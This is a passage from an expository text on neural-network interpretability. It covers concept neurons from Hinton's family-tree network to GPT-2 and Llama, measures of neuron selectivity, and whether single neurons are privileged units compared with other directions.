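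Every person had a separate input unit, so the inputs contained no information about which people were similar. The 24 person units fed a group of six neurons, and the 12 relationship units fed another six. Two more layers, with 12 and six neurons, led to the 24 outputs.

Once the network was trained, Hinton could describe three of the six person neurons in words. Neuron 1 mainly separated English people from Italians. Neuron 2 reflected a person's generation, with medium activation for the middle generation. Neuron 6 showed which branch of the family a person belonged to. None of the six encoded a person's sex, probably because words like "aunt" already determine the sex of the answer. One of the relationship neurons did respond to the sex of the answer.

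The network used a distributed code for people. Colin, for example, was a pattern over six neurons, and each of those neurons responded to many people. Its code for nationality was nearly local. English people and their Italian counterparts had similar patterns, so facts about one family helped the network with the other. *Learning to See Analogies* (2020) describes this as arguably learning by analogy.

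#### What the labels rested on

Hinton read the labels from the neurons' incoming weights. Only one person unit is on at a time, so a neuron's pre-activation for Colin is the weight from Colin's unit, plus the bias if there is one. The neuron's 24 incoming weights therefore show how it responds to every possible person. Nobody can check a neuron in a language model this completely, because there are far too many possible texts.

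Hinton also made the weights easier to interpret by shrinking each one by 0.2% after every update (weight decay). Weights that did little to reduce the error shrank toward zero. Without weight decay, the network learned the examples in only 573 passes, but the weights that Hinton interpreted came from 1,500 passes with it. Weight decay sometimes made two neurons play the same role, each with weights half as large, because this halves the sum of the squared weights. Two neurons would then represent one concept, as in code A.

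The labels have limits even in this small network. Hinton didn't name the roles of the other three person neurons, and the paper doesn't report how removing the nationality neuron affected the answers. The labels therefore describe which people activated a neuron, which is weaker evidence than a test of how the network used it.

#### Would the same neurons appear again?

Hinton trained the network twice from different random weights. It got all four remaining facts right in one run and three in the other. The paper shows the person weights from only one run, so readers can't tell whether the other network also had a nationality neuron.

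Because of permutation symmetry, such a neuron could appear at any of the six positions. It might not appear at all if the second network spread nationality over several neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found that few neurons had counterparts across the language models they compared. Liu and colleagues found that tiny changes to the starting weights, with a standard deviation of one millionth, produced a quite different network for adding numbers, although its modules stayed mostly in the same places.

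Neither result comes from family trees. Most runs would probably represent nationality somehow because it is so useful for this task, but it would take many runs to find out how often it has its own neuron.

### Grandmother cells and the Jennifer Aniston neuron

In neuroscience, a grandmother cell is a neuron that responds only to one person or object. The name comes from a story Jerry Lettvin told students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology around 1969. In it, a surgeon erases a patient's concept of "mother" by removing several thousand neurons, then turns to the concept of "grandmother". So even in the story, a concept had thousands of neurons that responded only to it.

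The best-known evidence comes from Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*. They recorded from eight epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures. The electrodes were in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory that includes the hippocampus. They recorded 993 units, some of them single neurons and others small groups that the electrodes couldn't separate. Of these units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded consistently to different pictures of the same person, animal, building or object.

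One neuron responded to all seven pictures that showed the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself and to none of the other 80 pictures, including those of her with Brad Pitt. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name, although the name has no visual features in common with the pictures.

Quian Quiroga and colleagues didn't conclude that these were grandmother cells. Eight of the 51 units responded to two different people or things, and the researchers could show only a tiny sample of what each patient knew. The next day, the Aniston neuron responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*. If each neuron had only one preferred person, the researchers would also have been very lucky to find that person among about 90 pictures.

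Waydo and colleagues used data from 1,425 units to turn this last point into an estimate. An average session had 42 units and 88 pictures. If each unit responded to only one of 10,000 familiar things, about 0.4 units per session would respond to at least one picture. The actual average was 7.9. They concluded that a neuron most likely responds to between 0.2% and 1% of things. If the figure is 0.54% and an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 objects, each neuron would respond to about 50 to 150 of them, and each object would activate about five million neurons.

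The 0.54% figure looks somewhat high, because it implies about 16 responsive units per session, twice as many as the researchers found. A share of about 0.24% would match their count and lower the estimate to roughly 25 to 70 objects per neuron. Even that may be too many, since the patients saw mostly familiar things and electrodes tend to miss neurons that are almost always silent. The neurons might also signal that something is familiar or recent instead of identifying it, and each could then respond to only one or a few of the things the patient had recently seen.

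Bowers suggested that the 50 to 150 things might all be the same person. Plaut and McClelland pointed out that a neuron responding to only one thing could respond to 0.2% of all things only if there were 500 things in total.

Other parts of the brain use denser codes. Waydo and colleagues cite recordings from a visual area in monkeys where neurons responded to about a third of the stimuli. The hippocampus doesn't have one fixed coding density. *Neuronal allocation and sparse coding of episodic memories in the human hippocampus* found signs of sparse coding only for items that people later remembered, while *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* found that the code for five broad picture categories was spread over many neurons.

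## Measuring how well a neuron matches a concept

A programmer can check whether a neuron can be called a "cat neuron" by treating it as a classifier. They choose a threshold, count any activation above it as "cat", and compare the results with labelled inputs. There are several ways to score the match, and a neuron can look near-perfect on one score but poor on another.

### Four scores for one neuron

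Suppose a neuron "fires" when its activation is above the threshold. The two most common scores are

precision = cat inputs on which it fires / all inputs on which it fires

recall = cat inputs on which it fires / all cat inputs

Precision tests whether the neuron responds only to cats. Neither score tests whether other neurons respond to cats as well.

Both scores change with the threshold. The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, covers all thresholds at once. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate, which is the share of other inputs on which the neuron fires. The area under it equals the chance that a random cat input gives a higher activation than a random other input, with ties counting as half:

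AUC = P(h_cat > h_other) + ½ P(h_cat = h_other)

Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The class selectivity index compares averages and needs no threshold:

index = (m₁ − m₂) / (m₁ + m₂)

Here m₁ is the neuron's mean activation on the class where that mean is highest, and m₂ is its mean activation on all other inputs. For a ReLU neuron, the index runs from 0 to 1. For gated neurons, it can fall outside this range because the two means can have opposite signs. With m₁ = 1 and m₂ = −0.9, for example, the index is 19.

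A neuron can score high on the selectivity index and still be a poor detector of a concept. Suppose a neuron in the digit classifier is tested on 1,000 images of each digit. Its activation is 1 on 100 of the 7s and on 10 images of every other digit, and 0 on the rest. Then m₁ is 0.1, m₂ is 0.01 and the index is 0.09 / 0.11, or about 0.82. But the neuron misses 900 of the 7s, and 90 of the 190 images that activate it show other digits.

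The index is high because it depends only on the ratio of the two means, which is ten to one here. It would stay the same if there were 1,000 classes instead of ten, although precision would collapse:

| Score | 10 classes | 1,000 classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selectivity index | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| AUC | 0.545 | 0.545 |
| Recall | 10% | 10% |
| Precision | 53% | 1% |

### The butterfly neurons in AlexNet

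Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared such scores on AlexNet, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They ran about 1.3 million photographs through the network and kept the 721,536 it classified correctly. They recorded 2,738 neurons in the fully connected layer fc6, 2,239 in fc7, and 233 channels of the last convolutional layer.

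Earlier work measured precision on only the 60 images that activated a neuron most, and called the neuron an object detector if more than 75% of those images showed the same thing. In AlexNet's fc7 layer, 14 neurons were well above that threshold, with a precision over 0.9, and 1,487 neurons had a selectivity index above 0.9.

Neurons scored much lower on a stricter measure. Gale and colleagues lowered each neuron's activation threshold from the top until the first image of another class appeared, then calculated the share of the favoured class's images already above it. A neuron that perfectly separated its class from all others would score 100%, but the best neuron in the network, number 255 in fc7, scored 8%. Its favoured class was the monarch butterfly, and it had scored high on the other two measures, with a precision of 0.97 and an index of 0.9.

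Neuron 1199 in fc6 also responds most strongly to monarch butterflies. Of the 60 images that activated it most, 59 showed a monarch, but the dataset contained 1,241 monarch images, so recall at that threshold was 5%. The neuron's activation was zero on 72 of the monarch images.

Lowering the threshold detects more monarchs but also more of the other images, which vastly outnumber them. Only about one image in 580 shows a monarch. The researchers looked for the best compromise using a score called informedness, which is recall minus the false-positive rate. A neuron that fired on 95% of the monarchs and 4% of everything else would have a high informedness of 0.91. But it would fire on about 1,200 monarchs and 28,800 other images, so 96% of its firings would be mistakes. Gale and colleagues put the share of mistakes at over 99% for the neuron with the highest informedness, which was also 0.91.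 With these image counts, the share can be at most about 98% at that score, but the neuron is a poor detector either way.

The selectivity index misleads for another reason, which is that even a modest m₁ produces a high index when m₂ is tiny. Neuron 1199 has a tiny m₂ because its activation is zero on about 597,000 images. In the extreme case, a neuron that fires on a single image has an index of 1 for that image's class. A neuron can also seem selective for two classes at once. Neuron 0 in fc7 had an index of 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, although the most common class among its top images was orangutans. The index can also be too low. A neuron that is strongly active on every image but always slightly more active on one class separates that class perfectly, yet its index is near zero.

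Gale and colleagues concluded that networks of this kind don't learn object detectors in their hidden layers, though they admit that this partly depends on how "detector" is defined. By one standard they consider reasonable, a neuron should, at some threshold, fire on most images of its class and on more images of that class than of all others combined. The second condition is very hard to meet with 1,000 classes; for monarchs, it requires a false-positive rate below about 0.17%. A neuron for something found in a tenth of all photographs could meet it far more easily.

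The result also depends on the list of concepts, which here was the network's 1,000 classes. Neuron 1199 might respond to an orange-and-black pattern that shows clearly in many monarch photographs but not in others. It would then be a poor butterfly detector, though it might detect the pattern well. A low score on every class therefore shows only that the neuron matches none of the listed classes.

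A second experiment depended less on the list. The researchers generated images that strongly activated each neuron and asked volunteers whether the images had a familiar object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of the volunteers said yes for only 3.1% of the fc6 neurons, compared with 59.3% of the output units. This makes it unlikely that many fc6 neurons detect everyday objects outside the 1,000 classes. But colours, shapes and textures didn't count as objects, so a neuron that detected one of those would still have failed the test.

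### Plotting every activation

A plot of all the activations shows problems that a single score can hide. In a jittered density plot, each input is a dot placed horizontally by the neuron's activation and vertically at random, which keeps the dots from covering each other. The plot contains the same numbers as one column of the inputs-by-neurons matrix. Gale and colleagues marked the monarchs in their plot of neuron 1199, and the marks range from 0 to the maximum of 95.

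Berkeley, Dawson and colleagues (1995) introduced these plots for hidden neurons in *Density Plots of Hidden Value Unit Activations Reveal Interpretable Bands*. In their network, trained to judge logic problems, the dots for the neurons fell into distinct bands. Dawson and Medler (1996), in *Of Mushrooms and Machine Learning*, explain how to interpret a band by collecting the inputs that fall into it and working out which features they share. The researcher starts from the activations rather than from a concept, which reverses the usual procedure.

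Their example is a network with four hidden neurons that learned to classify 8,124 descriptions of mushrooms as edible or not. Every mushroom in one neuron's two higher bands smelled foul, which marks it as poisonous. Another neuron had a band containing both poisonous mushrooms that smelled foul or musty and edible ones that smelled of almond or anise, and the network needed a second neuron to tell them apart. For about 97% of the edible mushrooms, all four neurons stayed in their lowest band. The network classified these mushrooms as edible because its neurons had detected no sign of poison, so a search for a neuron that fires on most edible mushrooms would have failed.

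Berkeley suggested in 1997 that bands like these narrow the difference between symbols and the finer features Smolensky had proposed. *Coarse Coding in Value Unit Networks* calls that conclusion premature. The bands also depend on the type of neuron. These networks used a Gaussian activation function, which peaks at one sum and falls off on both sides. Berkeley and colleagues didn't find bands to be typical of neurons with the more common S-shaped function, so there is little reason to expect them in ReLU or SwiGLU layers.

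### The face neuron

In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained a network on unlabeled frames from 10 million YouTube videos. Each neuron received inputs from only a small region of the layer below, so the network wasn't fully connected. The researchers tested every neuron on 37,000 images, of which 13,026 showed faces. For each neuron, they tried 20 thresholds and kept the one with the highest accuracy, the share of all images classified correctly.

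| Classifier | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Always answering "no face" | 64.8% |
| Best neuron with random weights | 67.0% |
| Best neuron in the first layer | 71.0% |
| Best neuron after training without faces | 72.5% |
| Best of 100,000 simple filters | 74.0% |
| Best neuron after normal training | 81.7% |

The 81.7% score is less impressive given that never answering "face" would score 64.8%. It is also slightly too high, because the researchers chose the neuron and its threshold on the same images they used to report the score. But the best neuron in the network with random weights was chosen the same way and reached only 67%, so lucky selection can't explain much of the result. The drop to 72.5% without faces in the training data is good evidence that the neuron had learned something about faces in particular. The best neurons for cat faces and human bodies scored lower, at about 75% and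 77%, against the same baseline.

The neuron's usefulness as a detector depends on the mix of test images. Suppose it correctly classifies 81.7% of faces and 81.7% of other images. In the researchers' test set, where 35% of the images are faces, 71% of its firings would be correct. With the same threshold, only 12% would be correct in a collection with 3% faces.

### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network reads text one byte (roughly one character) at a time, updating its 4,096 units and predicting the next byte. Although it was trained without labels marking reviews as positive or negative, the distribution of one unit's final values on a set of film reviews had two peaks, one for negative reviews and one for positive ones.

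A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% of the film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues took the small difference to suggest that this unit held almost all of the network's information about sentiment. OpenAI's announcement, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), likewise described the neuron as containing "almost all of the sentiment signal".

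The comparison doesn't support that conclusion. It shows that the neuron is nearly sufficient for the task, but the other 4,095 units could hold the same information again. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested this by training new classifiers with the neuron left out:

| Units used | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 4,096 | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
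| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| The sentiment neuron only | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

SST and MR contain short excerpts from film reviews, CR contains product reviews, and IMDB contains the full-length film reviews that Radford and colleagues had used. Leaving out the neuron never lowered accuracy by more than 0.7 percentage points. Using it alone lowered accuracy by about three points on three of the datasets and by less than one on IMDB, so the original test happened to use the dataset on which the neuron looked best.

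Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on SST, each with 100 randomly chosen units, and most of them beat the sentiment neuron. It is still remarkable that one unit can nearly match a hundred. When the researchers retrained the network, a strongly predictive neuron appeared again, with its sign reversed. A single neuron can therefore predict sentiment well, even though information about sentiment is also spread widely over the layer. This resembles a local code with many spare neurons, except that most of the spares are weak predictors on their own.

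Because the classifiers were new, the retest shows which activations can be used to predict sentiment, but the network itself may use different ones. Precision, recall, AUC and the selectivity index have the same limitation, because they measure a correlation between activations and labels and their formulas don't include the neuron's outgoing weights. Setting those weights to zero would remove the neuron's effect on the output but leave every score unchanged. Radford and colleagues also tested their neuron's effect on the output. When they held its value at one extreme, the network wrote mostly positive reviews, and at the other, mostly negative ones.

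### Testing the scores themselves

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, asked which scores can tell a correct label from one that is too narrow or too broad. They give the example of a neuron that fires on pets, tested on two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo:

| Proposed label | Precision | Recall | Intersection over union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
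| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Pet" and "animal" get the same precision, and "pet" and "dog" get the same recall. (Oikarinen and colleagues swap the two names because they treat the label as a prediction of the neuron's activity.) Intersection over union is the number of inputs that both activate the neuron and fit the label, divided by the number that do at least one of the two. Only the correct label gets a perfect score on this measure.

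The researchers turned this idea into two checks. They randomly removed half of a concept's labels, or added wrong ones until there were twice as many, and a sound score should fall in both cases. Of 18 scores, only five clearly passed both checks: correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union, the area under the precision–recall curve, and F1. The last of these combines precision and recall:

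F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the digit neuron with an index of 0.82, F1 is only 0.17.

AUC failed, mainly because it handles rare concepts badly. For example, a neuron might fire on all 100 cats in a set of 100,000 images and on nothing else. If half of the cats are black, changing the neuron's label from "cat" to "black cat" lowers precision from 1 to 0.5, but it lowers AUC only from 1 to 0.99975, because the 50 other cats are a tiny fraction of the 99,950 images without the label. The difference between mean activations, which is closely related to the selectivity index, also failed.

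Passing the checks is a minimum requirement. Correlation did best in a second test, on units whose correct labels the researchers already knew. But it passed the two checks only on a random sample of inputs. When half the sample was made up of the inputs that activated the neuron most strongly, correlation could no longer reliably detect labels that were too broad.

### Recent scores for language models

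Work on language models uses both kinds of score. *ExpertLens* (2025) and *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) rank neurons by the area under the precision–recall curve, using texts with and without a concept. Arora and colleagues used AUC to look for neurons that track the same meaning across languages. One neuron that responds to words like "largest" and "biggest" had a perfect AUC of 1 for the concept of size. Another scored 0.889 for size, but its description was "the word *più* in an Italian context". *Più* means "more", so this neuron probably responds to a word that is common in comparisons of size, even when something else is being compared.

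In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) compared two neurons in a language model that both respond to JavaScript. They used each neuron to select functions from a large collection of code in several programming languages, up to the amount of JavaScript in the collection. The first neuron's selection had an F1 of 0.98. The second's had an F1 of 0.09, barely above the 0.06 of a random selection, because that neuron also fired on web code in general and on related languages. The first result is far better than anything Gale and colleagues found in AlexNet, but it comes from one hand-picked neuron and a collection containing only code.

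Precision and recall can also describe a neuron's effect on the output. *Failure by Interference* (2025) examined how neurons in several models help predict the right number of closing brackets. A few promoted the correct token nearly every time it was needed, but none promoted it only then, and most had both low precision and low recall.

Other recent scores don't require a list of concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) measures how similar the images that activate a unit are to each other, giving more weight to strong activations. A second network computes the similarities, so the score depends on which images that network represents as similar. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026) points out that a unit with a clear, consistent label can still score low if the items that activate it are spread widely in the second network's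 representation space. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) avoids the second network by counting two inputs as similar if they activate many of the same units.

*Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) divides the inputs into clusters and calculates the share of a neuron's total activation energy that comes from the cluster that activates it most. With the ten digits as clusters, the example neuron would score 53%, the same as its precision, and its poor recall wouldn't affect the score.

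Dravid and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed way to measure whether a neuron has a single meaning, and they treat their own scores as rough indicators. One score compares a neuron's output vector with the vector for every token in the vocabulary and measures how far a few tokens stand out from the rest. It needs neither test inputs nor a list of concepts, but it covers only what the neuron promotes. A neuron that promotes one word may do so in many unrelated contexts.

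## Whether single neurons are better units than other directions

Precision, F1 and the other scores can also rate a combination of neurons. A programmer chooses a weight for every neuron in the layer, multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results:

v · h = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + vₙhₙ

The list of weights v defines a direction. A single neuron is the direction with one weight of 1 and zeros everywhere else. An activation heatmap shows only these directions, so its usefulness depends on whether they are more meaningful than other directions.

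### The rotation argument

Nothing in the next layer's computation favours single neurons over other directions. In the digit classifier, the score for 7 is a weighted sum of all 128 activations plus a bias, and training can give those weights any values. If the classification depends on whether an image contains a loop, that information can be spread thinly over all 128 neurons, and W₂ can still extract it.

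The argument is strongest for a network with no nonlinearity. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, work it out for two layers without biases. If R is a rotation, R⁻¹R changes nothing, so

W₂W₁x = (W₂R⁻¹)(RW₁)x

Each neuron in the network on the right is a mixture of the old ones, but the two networks give the same output for any given input. Since R can be any rotation, a neuron in such a network could represent anything.

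The same is true of some of the best-known evidence that concepts are directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) cites the finding that, in some lists of numbers that represent words, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen". Rotating all the lists together doesn't change how accurate that sum is, so the finding isn't evidence about the individual entries in the lists.

ReLU breaks the argument because it acts on each entry separately. Take the pre-activations (1, −1) and a rotation of 45 degrees anticlockwise, which turns (a, b) into ((a − b)/√2, (a + b)/√2):

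| Order of steps | After the first step | After the second step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU, then rotation | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Rotation, then ReLU | (1.41, 0) | (1.41, 0) |

A later layer can't always undo the difference. Without the rotation, ReLU turns both (1, −1) and (1, −2) into (1, 0), so later layers receive the same input for both. If the rotation comes first, ReLU outputs (1.41, 0) and (2.12, 0), which are still distinct. Reordering the neurons doesn't cause this problem, so the nonlinearity preserves permutation symmetry but not rotation symmetry.

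### What a privileged basis does and doesn't imply

A privileged basis is a set of axes that the architecture treats differently from rotated ones. The neurons of an MLP block form one because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. The entries of the block's output and of the residual stream aren't designed to form one, since no nonlinearity acts on each entry separately.

This is consistent with the point about the next layer. If a programmer rotates the activation vector after the nonlinearity and builds the reverse rotation into W₂, the scores stay the same, so the rotated axes hold the same information. But they generally couldn't be the neurons of another ReLU layer, because mixing activations can produce negative values, which ReLU never outputs.

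A privileged basis may lead training to align concepts with neurons. If one neuron combines the evidence for a loop, its nonlinearity can set weak evidence to zero. When the loop direction is spread over many neurons, no single nonlinearity acts on the combined evidence. According to *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), researchers often informally credit such nonlinearities with making any neurons interpretable.

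A privileged basis doesn't guarantee meaningful neurons, though. The digit classifier has the same privileged basis before training, when its neurons compute random sums of pixels. Training then rewards correct answers, which the network can produce with either a distributed code or a local one.

Brown and colleagues tested how much the axes matter to a trained network. They took a convolutional network that classified small colour photographs with 92% accuracy, randomly rotated the pre-activations of its first layer, froze that layer and retrained the rest. They then did the same to the second layer, and so on. Retraining couldn't undo the rotations, and the error rose about as much as if they had left the frozen layers untrained. The axes therefore mattered a great deal to the computation, but the test doesn't show whether a person could name what each axis responds to.

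### Judging random directions by eye

The best-known evidence against single neurons as better units comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took a network trained on MNIST and found the test images that activated a given neuron most. They then found the images with the highest randomly weighted sum of all the neurons' activations, which corresponds to a random direction. One neuron's top images were 5s, 0s and 6s with a round stroke at the bottom. The top images for one random direction were 2s with a loop at the lower left.

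AlexNet gave similar results on photographs. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that there was "no distinction" between neurons and random combinations of them, and suggested that meaning lies in the whole space of activation vectors.

The test was informal. For MNIST, the paper shows four rows of images for neurons and four for random directions, but it doesn't count successes or use independent judges. It is also easy to find a theme in the top images, because images that look alike tend to have similar activation vectors. The images furthest along almost any direction are therefore likely to come from one or two groups of similar images.

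### Counting detectors before and after a rotation

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced judgement by eye with a count. They assembled images labelled, mostly pixel by pixel, with more than a thousand concepts, including colours, textures, objects and scenes. They tested the 256 channels in the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places.

For each channel, they set a threshold that the activation exceeded at only 0.5% of positions. They stretched the channel's grid of activations to the size of the image, marked the region above the threshold, and used intersection over union to compare it with the labelled region for every concept. A channel counted as a detector if its best score was above 0.04.

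That threshold is low, since two regions of equal size meet it if they share about 8% of their area. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not how the networks compared.

They then applied a random rotation to the 256 channels and counted again. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. The smaller the rotation, the less the number fell. If random directions matched concepts as often as single channels do, the number would have stayed about the same.

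The rotated layer had lost no information, because a later layer could reverse the rotation and compute the same outputs. A network's accuracy therefore doesn't depend on whether its axes are readable. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer version of the study, also compared the best channel for each of five concepts with the best rotated axis, and the channel was the better match for most of them.

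#### Why the two studies disagree

Szegedy and colleagues accepted any common property they could see in a handful of top images. A random direction can pass this test but fail the one Bau and colleagues used, which required a match with a concept from a fixed list, measured over a whole dataset.

In a layer with 256 channels, a random direction of length 1 gives a typical channel a weight of about 1/16. If one channel detects lamps, the random direction is a poor lamp detector, because it includes about a sixteenth of that channel's signal, mixed with signals from the other 255. But the direction's weighted sum of the channels is highest on images where several heavily weighted channels are active together, and those images may well look alike.

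The count is better evidence, at least for convolutional channels and for concepts on the list. It leaves out directions that detect something nobody labelled. Both studies also compared neurons only with random directions, so carefully chosen directions could still be better than neurons. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that researchers can often find combinations of neurons that encode a single feature, and cites this as support for treating directions as the basic units.

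### Do the same neurons appear in different networks?

An axis can be special because it matches a human concept or because it reappears when someone trains a second network from scratch. Researchers can test whether an axis reappears without a list of concepts. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) stress in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* that the two properties are independent, so an axis could recur in every network without matching any concept that people have named.

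Many standard measures of similarity between networks don't change when a layer is rotated, so they can't detect neurons that recur across networks. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, designed one that does change under rotation. It finds the best pairing of neurons between two networks and averages the correlations between partners. If one layer has three neurons and the other six, each neuron in the smaller layer can split its weight among several partners.

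The matching has to use all neurons equally. If each neuron were paired with its best match, even if other neurons shared that match, a very wide layer would seem similar to any other layer, because it contains a match for almost any neuron.

Using this measure, Khosla and Williams found that single neurons in deep layers responded more alike across networks than expected by chance, in both brains and artificial networks. *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports similar agreement between individuals, between artificial networks with different architectures, and between those networks and brains. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) attributes such agreement to hard tasks, whose constraints push different systems towards the same solutions.

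The neurons of separately trained networks are far from a complete match. Brown and colleagues matched the neurons of image networks trained from different random starts. The match hardly improved in wider networks, and in all but the narrowest it was worse than the match between two untrained networks. Ainsworth and colleagues had mixed the weights of matched networks, which does less damage when the networks are wide. Brown and colleagues point out that the same is true of mixing a trained network with a random one, which suggests that wide networks simply tolerate noise better.

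#### Recurring neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues compared neurons across five GPT-2 models, using a rotation as a baseline. For each neuron in one model, they found the highest correlation with any neuron in another model. They then replaced the second model's neurons with randomly weighted mixtures of them, which is roughly a rotation, and found the highest correlation with any mixture. The difference between the two correlations, averaged over the other four models, is the neuron's excess correlation. If a neuron's highest correlation averages 0.8 with real neurons and 0.2 with mixtures, its excess correlation is 0.6.

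The subtraction matters because a search through tens of thousands of candidates turns up some high correlations by chance. In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) had an excess correlation above 0.5. In GPT2-small, the share was 4.16%.

The share of neurons that count as recurring depends on the chosen cut-off. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* measured this share in GPT-2 Small late in training and got 11.3% at a cut-off of 0.4, 5.7% at 0.5 and 2.4% at 0.6. The study also found that ablating the recurring neurons changed the model's predictions far more than ablating all the others. Taken literally, this means the model could lose about 94% of its neurons with little harm, which is surprising enough to need replication.

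Gurnee and colleagues found that recurring neurons were usually easy to describe. Many activate on a particular word or part of a word. Eighteen letters of the alphabet each have a recurring neuron that activates most on the letter by itself and less strongly on tokens beginning with it. Another neuron activates when the previous token contains a comma, and others activate on places in Canada or Japan. Recurring neurons typically have negative pre-activations on most tokens and strongly positive ones on a few.

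A neuron can be readable even if it has no close counterpart in other models. For example, one model might have a neuron for Canada and another a neuron for all of North America. Because so few neurons recur across models, Gurnee and colleagues concluded that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a network does, which goes a little further than the evidence.

#### Axes without a nonlinearity

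de Varda and colleagues looked for special axes where the architecture gives little reason to expect them, in the residual stream. They compared 12 language models by finding, for each entry of one model's residual stream, the best-correlated entry in another's, and then measuring the correlation on new sentences. It averaged 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap is small, but it had the same sign in all 12 comparisons.

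They also compared the entries with brain scans of people reading the same sentences, and with linguistic features such as whether a word is pleasant. The original axes again did better than random ones, but the best rotation they could find did better still, by a wide margin for the other models and the linguistic features. They call the original axes "partially canonical".

Most of this advantage comes from training. In small Pythia models, it averaged 0.003 at the start of training, which could be chance, and 0.014 at the end. One possible cause is Adam, a common training algorithm that scales each weight's update separately and so treats the axes differently from rotated axes. These results are for entries of the residual stream, so they don't show how special the neurons in MLP blocks are.

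### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues tested neurons by their role in the model's behaviour. A circuit is a small set of units that accounts for the model's behaviour on a task. If the model computes along directions unrelated to its neurons, accounting for that behaviour should take a very large number of neurons.

The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B and a standard set of sentences for subject–verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". Each sentence has a counterpart in which the subject switches between singular and plural, in this case "The secretary near the cars". The sentences follow four templates, and for each template they used 300 pairs to find a circuit and 40 others to test it.

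They compared circuits built from several kinds of unit:

- MLP activations, which are the neurons
- MLP outputs, attention outputs and entries of the residual stream
- features from sparse autoencoders trained on the MLP outputs, attention outputs or residual stream

To find a circuit, they estimated how much each unit contributed to the preference for the correct verb and kept those with the highest scores. They tested the circuit by ablating all the remaining units of the same kind, setting each to its average activation.

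#### Faithfulness and completeness

Let m be the logit of the correct verb minus the logit of the wrong one. The two test scores are

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m of the full model − m with nothing)

completeness = (m without the circuit − m with nothing) / (m of the full model − m with nothing)

"With nothing" means with all units ablated. Suppose m is 4 for the full model and 0 with nothing. If the circuit alone gives 3.8, its faithfulness is 0.95. If the model without the circuit gives 0.4, the circuit's completeness is 0.1. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness, so a lower completeness score is better, despite the name.

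A circuit can be faithful even if a second, equally good circuit exists elsewhere in the model. Low completeness rules out a second circuit, because it means that the units outside the first one can't perform the task.

#### A hundredfold difference

Circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits of MLP outputs, which is why earlier comparisons based on outputs made neurons look so much worse than sparse autoencoder features.

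Arora and colleagues think the difference arises because activations have a privileged basis and outputs don't. The estimated contributions fit this explanation, since a few activations had very large scores while the scores of outputs were more even. A comparison with randomly rotated activations would test the explanation more directly, because outputs also differ from activations in other ways. For instance, Llama's MLP blocks have 14,336 activations but only 4,096 outputs.

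#### The attribution method

Part of the remaining gap between neurons and sparse autoencoder features came from how the researchers estimated contributions. They first used integrated gradients, which moves each unit's activation in small steps from its value on the counterpart sentence to its value on the original and averages the gradient of m along the way. The unit's score is that average times the total change in its activation. This method took ten backward passes through the model and can be noisy in deep networks.

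They then switched to RelP, which needs only one pass. RelP fixes some parts of the calculation, such as the proportions in an attention map and the e⁻ᶻ factor in SiLU, at their values for the current sentence. This makes most of the model linear for the purpose of assigning credit.

The gated neurons need one more correction because their activation is still a product of two sums. If the sums are 2 and 3, the usual calculation credits each with 2 × 3 = 6. The total is 12, twice the actual product, so RelP halves the credit.

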